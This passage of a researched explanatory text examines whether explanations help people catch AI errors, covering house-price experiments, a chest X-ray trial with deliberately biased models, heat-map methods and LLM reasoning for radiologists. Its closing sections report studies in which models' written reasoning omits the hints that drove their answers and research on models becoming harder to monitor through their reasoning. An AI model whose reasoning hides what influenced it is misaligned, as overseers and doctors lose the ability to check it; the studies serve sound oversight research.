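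On this account, over-reliance is partly a choice about where to spend effort. This may help explain the flat-price results, because participants were paid the same however accurate they were, and eight weights take more effort to study than a single predicted price. It does not explain everything. People in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* earned a bonus for accuracy and could not get the largest one by copying the model. Yet among those who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, only about 5% mentioned using them to check the model's reasoning. More of them used the highlights to read faster.

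Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people even if it doesn't let them verify a prediction. They say it can also steer people towards information of their own, such as by indicating that the model is unreliable for this kind of case. The warning about unusual flats, for example, improved people's estimates without giving them a way to check any price.

A defender of Fok's theory could reply that the warning helped people see that a prediction was probably wrong, which is a weak form of verification. If that counts, the theory is hard to disagree with but less informative. Either way, a short message about when the model fails may be more useful than a full account of how it works.

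### Measuring whether people rely on a model appropriately

All these results depend on how researchers measure reliance. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a measure called weight of advice,

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|,

where u₁ is a person's first estimate, m the model's prediction and u₂ the person's final estimate. Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. It also made no significant difference whether the screen called the source of the black-box predictions a model or a "Human Expert".

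Weight of advice measures how far people move towards a prediction, but not whether they should have moved. Going halfway towards a bad prediction gives the same 0.5 as going halfway towards a good one. The measure can also miss a model's influence. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier flats made first estimates that were already close to predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the formula. The researchers therefore collected all the first estimates before introducing the model.

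Judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right can also be misleading. Fok distinguishes between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it as a strategy. Suppose a model is right about 90% of cases of a certain kind and a doctor about 60%, and the doctor cannot tell which cases the model gets wrong. Her best strategy is to follow the model every time. If an experiment scores only outcomes, the one case in ten where the model is wrong would count as over-reliance, even though she could not have recognised the error.

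Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance on AI had mixed results, with a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so they provide little evidence about doctors, teachers or loan officers. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI's advice instead of using a working system.

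Whether people answer before they see the advice may matter most. Twenty of the 22 experiments used a procedure with several steps, in which people usually answer alone and then see the advice. Asking for that first answer can change how people use the advice. In the flat-price experiments, showing the weights did harm only when people had not first priced the flats themselves. A doctor whose software shows its prediction as soon as she opens the file gives no first answer, so experiments that ask for one may underestimate how often she would follow a wrong prediction.

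## Chest X-rays and a biased model: whether heat maps let clinicians catch errors

The people who priced the flats were members of the public, but doctors might be better at noticing when a model has gone wrong. Regulators have partly relied on this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The usual way to show that logic for medical images is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction.

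*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of whether heat maps help clinicians reject bad predictions. The 457 participants, from 13 US states, were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients.

### A model built to be wrong

Each clinician received nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot meet the body's needs. The cause can be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or several of these at once, so clinicians judged each one separately. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

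The first two cases had no model predictions. The next six included predictions, three from a sound model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. The last case included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

*Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists three biases. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two conditions in the same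 case were the normal ones.

Clinicians alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or took away, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model. The interval for that recovery is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heat maps may have done slight harm, had no effect, or recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. The 1.5-point gain from adding heat maps to the sound model is just as uncertain.

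Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly clear, according to The Hospitalist. This follows from the trial's design, in which each biased model erred only by reporting a disease that was absent. Real models can also be biased toward missing a disease. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gives the example of a model that rates women as less likely to have heart failure because doctors have underdiagnosed it in women. The trial does not show whether heat maps would help clinicians notice a disease that a model had missed.

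The researchers meant the biased maps to be easy to spot. For the pneumonia bias, they trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The sound model's map for a patient with pneumonia highlighted the lung. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so highlighted bones should have been a warning. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions, but that "this was surprisingly not the case".

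### How software draws a heat map

The simplest heat map comes from the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where x is the image and S the network's score for a diagnosis. For each pixel, the gradient measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the score were a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient would simply be the two weights. In a deep network it differs from image to image and usually looks speckled. A method called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the maps.

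A gradient can also be close to zero where the evidence is strongest. If a lung is already so cloudy that more cloudiness would hardly raise the score, the gradient there is tiny, even though the cloudiness is the reason for the prediction. Integrated gradients, the method Steerling uses to point to words, avoids this by including gradients from fainter copies of the image.

Grad-CAM, the commonest method in clinical studies, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer contains many detectors, each of which responds more or less strongly in each region of the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients to give each detector k a weight αₖ for the diagnosis, then colours each region by

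max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the detector's response there. Suppose a network has two detectors, one for cloudy texture and one for the edges of bones. A pneumonia model might give them weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and an age model weights of 0 and 0.6.

| Region | Cloudy texture | Bone edges | Colour, pneumonia model | Colour, age model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower lung | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
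| Collarbone | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.36 | 1.80 |

The pneumonia model's map highlights the lung and the age model's map highlights the collarbone, much as in the trial. But the clinician sees only the colours. Real detectors are not named, and the clinician cannot tell from the sum which of them produced the 1.25. A coloured patch of lung could mean that the network responded to infected tissue, the border of the heart or a tube lying across the chest. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024) write in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* that a map can indicate where a model is "looking" but not what it "sees".

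The heat maps that highlight bones also don't show that the model is using age. A clinician could easily reject a rule such as "high risk because the patient is over 80", like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project, but has to guess what the model found in a highlighted collarbone. The COPD bias may have been even harder to show on a heat map, because a filter that alters the whole image leaves no particular area to highlight.

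### Maps that hardly depended on the model

Researchers already knew before the trial that some heat maps reveal little about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the scrambling test mentioned earlier in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heat map). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output, and drew a new map after each step to see whether it changed, as a faithful map should.

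Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Each method's map stayed almost the same however many layers were random. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess the labels of new digits, but guided backpropagation still highlighted much of a handwritten digit.

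Some methods multiply the gradient by the brightness of each pixel. When the network's weights became random, positive and negative scores in these maps changed places, but the outline of the bird in the test picture stayed visible. This is because a black pixel has a brightness of zero, so its score is zero whatever the network has learned. On an X-ray, where bones are bright and air is nearly black, such a map would tend to outline the skeleton even for a sound model.

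Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Its output strikingly resembled some of the heat maps. A doctor who finds a map convincing because it follows the anatomy may therefore be seeing only the anatomy, rather than what the model relied on.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results of these tests depend on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network, so it passed. According to the paper, such tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, not that the map is correct.

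AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a benchmark in which researchers from Stanford and New York University tested seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays, using three networks. The maps were less reliable than people had assumed, according to The Decoder. In 2023, Weina Jin and colleagues judged 16 heat-map methods insufficient for clinical use because they fell short on both faithfulness and plausibility.

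A companion paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), asked doctors when they would look at a heat map. The reported percentages are consistent with only six respondents. If so, five would look to verify a decision, and five would look when they doubted a prediction. None chose checking the model for bias, which the trial's participants needed to do.

### Other clinical tests

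Heat maps have also added little when the model was not deliberately biased. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad map as well. The improvement from adding the map amounts to about seven of the 875 gradings and was not statistically significant. When the maps led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

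In a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not make radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and adding numerical details did not help. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so faulty software cannot explain the result. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM maps while reading real chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

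Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, recorded where doctors looked when advice was dangerous. They put 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and an experimenter who played the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physicians chose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation and could revise their choice. In two cases, the recommended dose was far too high or too low.

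Each recommendation came with four explanations, such as the five most influential facts about the patient. Physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. How much physicians looked at an explanation was unrelated to how useful they said it was.

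This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The researchers used the same explanations for a patient whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so the explanations could not show which doses were unsafe. The physicians did reject unsafe advice more often than safe advice, apparently because of what they already knew about sepsis.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did vary the quality of the explanations. Eight doctors chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients in three rounds, at least a week apart. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the model's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw a list of the ten most important reasons for it. The improvement from adding the reasons was not significant, and practice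 may account for some of it, since the doctors saw the same patients each time. Their confidence rose more clearly, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

For ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the reasons with faulty ones, made by shuffling which fact went with which effect on the dose. The software's benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. The content of an explanation therefore seems to matter to doctors when it names facts they can check, such as yesterday's blood sugar. But the evidence is thin. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so some doctors may have chosen equally good doses and only felt less sure of them.

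He and colleagues had also adjusted their good explanations to agree with medical knowledge. One constraint, for example, makes the software less likely to list a rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin. It changes the explanation but not the network. Three specialists then judged 74.3% of the listed reasons fully correct, up from 52.5%, but they counted a reason as correct if it fitted medical guidance. If the network had learned to lower insulin when blood sugar rises, the adjusted explanation could hide the fault. The same procedure might have moved the colour on the biased pneumonia model's heat maps from the bones to the lung.

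### How good is the evidence?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 37 of which were about heat maps and other feature attributions. The studies had a median of ten clinicians each. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias and eight as having a low risk.

Studies that measured opinions mostly reported favourable views of explanations. Understanding improved in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and trust in 24 of 33. Decisions improved in 23 of 34, but the better-conducted studies were less encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. Another found that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the output, which casts doubt on the favourable ratings in other studies.

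The reviewers see more promise in explanations that use examples or medical concepts. The two studies in which explanations helped clinicians use AI more safely had 10 and 16 participants. One gave doctors evidence for and against each diagnosis to compare, and the other gave them similar past cases. The largest study in favour of examples had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and its main results concern understanding, trust and satisfaction.

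The review also says that the field has no randomised controlled trials, but it overlooks the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which had more than half as many clinicians as the 861 in all 51 studies combined. Including it would have strengthened the review's conclusion about heat maps and slightly softened its criticism of the field's quality.

### Why the maps did not help

Clinicians accepted the age model's false prediction of pneumonia even though its map highlighted the bones, as it should have. A more faithful map would have highlighted much the same places, so unfaithful maps, though a problem, do not explain the trial's result.

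Lack of training may have contributed. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model can be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, and someone who doesn't expect bias has little reason to treat coloured bones as evidence of it. The researchers suggest that clinicians may need more practice with such explanations and that text might work better than images. But the trial did not test how much training would help, because no one in it was trained. Testing that would require teaching half the clinicians what a bad map looks like and then giving everyone the same biased model.

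Time pressure is a less convincing cause. The trial was an online survey, not a ward round, although participants may have hurried through it. The physicians in the eye-tracking study spent more than five minutes on each patient, yet they gave the explanations little extra attention when the advice was unsafe.

The remaining possibility is that the task demands more than a heat map can provide. Nagendran and colleagues describe how an explanation is supposed to protect a patient. The doctor sees bad advice and its explanation, notices something wrong with the explanation, and rejects the advice. They cite an experiment outside medicine in which people followed advice more when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. So someone can see that an explanation is weak and still fail to reject the advice.

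The third step is also difficult with a heat map. The doctor has to know which regions matter for each disease, decide whether an odd patch of colour is an error or ordinary noise, and then work out whether the prediction is wrong. A prediction made for a bad reason can still be right, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia. The map does not show whether the prediction is right, so the doctor has to read the X-ray to find out.

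This account fits the evidence best. Heat maps failed even when they pointed to the right places and even when researchers designed them by hand, while lists of checkable facts influenced doctors in the insulin study. Studies of prostate scans found a similar contrast. Radiologists rated heat maps poorly in one study, but in another they graded lesions more accurately with explanations based on medical concepts, the approach described earlier for knee X-rays. These comparisons are between small studies with different designs, so they do not rule out the possibility that trained clinicians could use heat maps better.

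### Validation or explanation?

If explanations cannot protect individual patients, hospitals could rely on testing the model instead. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current methods are unlikely to show a doctor whether a particular prediction is sound, and that thorough validation, including on patients from other hospitals, is a more direct way to make AI safe. Medicine already works partly this way. Abgrall and colleagues point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works.

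Validation would easily have exposed the bias against older patients. Suppose a hospital tests the pneumonia model on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are 80 or over, and 60 of those 200 have pneumonia. The model flags all 200, so it is wrong about 140. If it is right about 85% of the other 800, its overall accuracy is 74%, which might seem mediocre but usable, but its accuracy among the oldest patients is only 30%.

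However, the hospital has to think of checking that group. Age is an obvious choice, but few people would compare X-rays by the filter used to process them. A harmful model can also pass tests on past records if the records share its fault, as with the asthma pattern. A model that misses heart failure in women would look accurate if the recorded diagnoses had missed it too.

Defenders of explanations reply that they can suggest what to test. Abgrall and colleagues describe researchers who used heat maps and artificially altered images to examine models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Some of the models relied on the patient's position or on the letter "R" marking the right side of the picture. In another case, a close look at a model of deaths in intensive care showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*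 recommends explanations for this purpose and suggests comparing the main reasons for correct and incorrect predictions.

These successes came from researchers who could study many images, form a suspicion and test it. A doctor looking at one patient's X-ray and its heat map can't do any of this. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because heat maps can help auditors find faults even if they don't help clinicians catch them at the bedside. Validation can then measure how much harm a suspected fault does.

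A hospital that knows where a model is unreliable could hide those predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. Nearly all the predictions that would be hidden were wrong. In those cases, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Another group saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of each prediction, which restored only part of the lost accuracy.

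Clinicians who saw the message also left more patients without a treatment they needed, particularly if they had never used AI at work. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure. The test also favored the method, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, while a hospital would have to guess which ones were wrong.

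A simpler measure would be to tell clinicians what validation found, for example that the model raises too many false alarms for patients over 80. A short warning like this helped people with the overpriced flats, but the trial of heat maps did not include one. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) gives doctors seven questions to ask before they trust a clinical AI tool. Two of them are whether researchers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong, but none calls for an explanation of the model's reasoning.

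## Diagnostic advice from language models: whether written reasoning helps

Clinicians in the heat-map trial had to guess what a coloured patch on an X-ray meant, and the researchers suggested that explanations in words might work better. Given a patient's symptoms and scan, a language model can name a disease and explain, in ordinary medical prose, which findings point to it. Researchers call this step-by-step text a chain of thought, or written reasoning.

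Doctors can read a language model's written reasoning without any training, so it seems to meet the requirement of understandability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats an explanation's readability, its usefulness for a decision and its faithfulness to the model as separate qualities.

### Radiologists with and without the reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 cases from the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked alone, and three other groups each received advice from GPT-4 in a different form.

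| Advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists | How often GPT-4 was right | Gain over no advice, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 30 | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| A diagnosis with written reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

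Radiologists who saw written reasoning also did 7.2 points better (0.3 to 14.2) than those who saw only an answer. All three groups rated GPT-4's help about equally useful, so a survey of their opinions would not have shown the difference.

However, the advice itself also differed between the groups. Each token that a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so reasoning that comes before a diagnosis can change the diagnosis. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned first and 15 when it did not. If radiologists accepted 90% of the correct diagnoses in either form, those alone would make them right in 72% of cases with the reasoning and 67.5% without it, which would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

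Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they kept only cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. On these, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with written reasoning and 89.6% with a bare answer, and written reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The percentages are consistent with only eight cases. GPT-4 must have been right about nearly all of them for the radiologists to score so high, so this check provides little evidence about wrong advice.

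They also kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with written reasoning as with the bare answer (1.1 to 2.5). The benefit may be real, but it is probably smaller than 7.2 points.

### Did the reasoning expose wrong answers?

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise when to overrule the model. Their figures support this only when written reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. When the first diagnosis on the list and its justification were both wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time. They followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with written reasoning and 30.6% with a bare answer, so the reasoning did not help them reject errors any more than a bare answer did.

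The list may have done harm because it looked complete. The researchers cite older psychological studies in which people who were shown a branching diagram of possible faults paid too little attention to faults missing from it. A radiologist who reads a list of five diseases may likewise stop looking for others.

The radiologists also did not seem to use the reasoning to test the diagnosis. Some of GPT-4's correct diagnoses came with faulty reasoning, and radiologists accepted these 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. The bare answers also included brief rationales, and radiologists accepted the correct ones 81.2% of the time when the rationale was faulty and 90.1% when it was sound. Part of the advantage of written reasoning therefore came from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses that had faulty reasoning.

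This may have an innocent explanation. Recognising a disease is easier than recalling it, so a radiologist who reads "manganese poisoning" may see at once that it fits the scan, whatever she thinks of the argument. The reasoning would then help mainly by persuading her to take an unfamiliar diagnosis seriously.

Only four of the 20 diagnoses with written reasoning were wrong, so all these figures rest on few errors. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so the radiologists and the model together did not achieve complementary performance. This version of GPT-4 is from early 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes on such cases. Doctors would then have less to correct, but they would also find each mistake harder to anticipate.

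### Mistakes a doctor would have made anyway

The 30% rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice may overstate the advice's influence, because a radiologist can make the same mistake as the model without any help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure how often that happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened in and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and further questions to ask. In the others, it produced diagnoses that the doctor could not see.

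When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses matched it 55.8% of the time when they could see it and 38.8% when they could not. Only the 17-point difference can be attributed to over-reliance, and it was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Counting every match as over-reliance would have given an estimate three times as large.

Overall the assistant seemed to help. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without. The result for the first diagnosis alone was inconclusive. The cases were deliberately hard, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer. Cusacovich and colleagues did not vary the reasons shown on the screen, so it is unclear whether any benefit came from the reasons or from the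 names of the diseases.

### Explanations that increased reliance but not accuracy

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which explanations did not make people's predictions more accurate. Half of the 320 participants, all members of the public, predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course, using facts such as study time, absences and earlier failures. The other half predicted whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

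Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the versions, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the text became more persuasive. People with neutral explanations followed GPT-4o more often than people who saw only its prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, increased reliance less than neutral ones did and made people slower.

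An unplanned analysis suggests why more reliance did not improve accuracy. People with explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. The losses on wrong predictions could then cancel the gains on right ones, as with the highlighted words in the beer reviews.

Whether a model explains its answer before or after giving it may matter, because an explanation written afterwards will usually support the answer even when it is wrong. Marusich and colleagues told GPT-4o to predict first and then explain, so the explanation could not have contributed to the prediction. GPT-4's reasoning about the scans came before the diagnosis and could have shaped it.

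In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the experiment mentioned earlier, 240 participants judged whether sellers of used cars were asking a reasonable price, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them reject wrong advice. The most accurate group was right 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every piece of advice.

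Some participants also saw two partial assessments, one that GPT-5.1 had made from the photographs and one from facts such as mileage and age. When the two agreed, people followed correct advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Yet the advice was no more likely to be right when the assessments agreed. Both came from the same model and could share the same mistake. A long chain of reasoning could similarly mislead a doctor who mistakes five steps that all point to one disease for five independent pieces of evidence.

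### When people can open the evidence

When people are given the evidence, they can also consult it instead of relying on an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowd workers claims to check, each with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty and the two documents behind the verdict, which the workers could click to open. Some workers also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The workers then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

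People named the documents as the most useful information, with or without an explanation and whether the verdict was right or wrong. Those with an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People who trusted the system tended to rely on its explanations, while people who trusted it less relied more on the documents. This is a drawback if the documents are meant to prevent over-reliance, because the users who trust the system most have the greatest need to check it.

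Easy access to the evidence probably matters too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with links to outside pages, in which people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own trial run, people had the documents at hand and no time limit, and they often read the documents and ignored the model altogether, which made its explanation almost superfluous. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question so that people had to consider the model's verdict.

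### What might reconcile the results

The table compares explanations with a bare answer in the three experiments that measured both.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | up 7.2 points | 81–90% → 91–94% | 25–31% → 30% |
| Used cars (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | up about 3 points | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62%, not significant |
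| Students and incomes (Marusich and colleagues) | no significant change | more often | more often |

(The ranges for radiologists depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

The experiments found different effects on accuracy, but none found that explanations made people better at rejecting wrong advice. Explanations can still raise accuracy by leading people to follow the model more closely, provided it is usually right. The meta-analysis of earlier experiments, described in the case on flat prices, gives little reason to expect explanations to do more.

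The obvious difference between the radiologists and the others is expertise. The radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses, while the people judging cars rejected about 40% of wrong advice. But the radiologists rejected just as many without the reasoning, so their higher rate came from their knowledge of medicine. The tutors described earlier were also trained, but they became more likely to accept GPT-4's wrong verdicts once they saw its reasons.

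The explanations also differed in content. One of the radiology cases was superior mesenteric artery syndrome, in which an artery presses on the bowel and blocks the way out of the stomach. If a model describes that pattern, a radiologist can look for it on the scan, even if she had not thought of it herself. An explanation of why a student will pass can only draw on facts already on the screen, such as no earlier failures. Those facts are easy to confirm, but they do not settle whether the student passed.

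Time may explain part of the benefit. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for how long radiologists spent, how long the advice was and how much they typed, the advantage of written reasoning over a bare answer shrank to about 2.5 points. This adjustment may remove too much, because written reasoning can help by prompting a radiologist to look at the scan again, which takes time. But the radiologists had no time limit, and a doctor on a busy ward may not have the extra time. The simulated consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

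An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing doctors the same diagnoses with and without reasoning. Many of the diagnoses would be wrong, and some of the reasoning would contain planted errors that the scan would reveal. Half the doctors would work under a time limit. None of the experiments above used this design.

### Planting a hint to test faithfulness

Even a doctor who makes good use of written reasoning may be wrong to take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by adding something that ought not to matter and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

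1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question. It answers B.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They read the reasoning. If it argues for C on medical grounds and leaves out the professor, it has omitted what drove the answer.

If the hint changes 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the reasoning scores 25% for faithfulness. Careful versions of the test also account for answers that change from one run to the next without any hint.

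Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test, in 2023, of whether models' written reasoning gives the real reasons for their answers. They rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the results showed that longer reasoning does not necessarily reveal more of what influenced an answer.

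In some newer tests, a second model reads the reasoning without the final answer and judges whether something influenced the first model. The influences in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) are planted answers, instructions that reward deliberate mistakes, and stored information about a user that can change a recommendation. The last is closest to a doctor's situation, where a line such as "probably pneumonia" in a referral letter could have the same effect as the professor's remark.

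A hint test can show that a model's reasoning leaves out a planted influence, but a model that mentions the professor may still leave out influences that nobody planted, so the test cannot show that its reasoning is complete. Exam questions with odd remarks attached are also unlike patient files, so a score of 25% on the questions is weak evidence of the exact figure for the files.

### Will written reasoning become more faithful?

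Much of the current research on this question comes from people who want to oversee AI agents, software that carries out long tasks with little supervision. They use an agent's written reasoning to catch it before it does something harmful, so they need to know how much the text reveals. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that its pre-release tests show a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. The institute's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

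In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two indirect signs of how well a model can be monitored through its written reasoning. The first is how well the model solves problems without writing anything down, because a model that no longer needs the text to do the work may leave the work out of it. The second is how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning, because a model with more control could also leave more out. Better basic training improves the first ability, and later stages of training can increase the second. Wang and colleagues call the two measures imperfect but expect that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

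*The First Few Tokens Matter* found that, across 12 models, the relationship between control over the reasoning and how much the reasoning revealed to a monitor varied with the task and the test, which is one reason for caution about such measures. None of this research involved doctors, but a doctor who reads written reasoning as an account of how the model reached a diagnosis depends, as a monitor does, on what the reasoning reveals.

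### A faithful report or an argument a doctor can check?

A doctor may not need the written reasoning to be faithful to how the model reached its answer. A radiologist can check that an artery is pressing on the bowel without knowing what happened inside GPT-4, just as mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. If the finding is there and the diagnosis follows from it, the patient gets the right treatment even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Doctors already accept explanations from colleagues who may also have worked out their reasons after reaching a conclusion.

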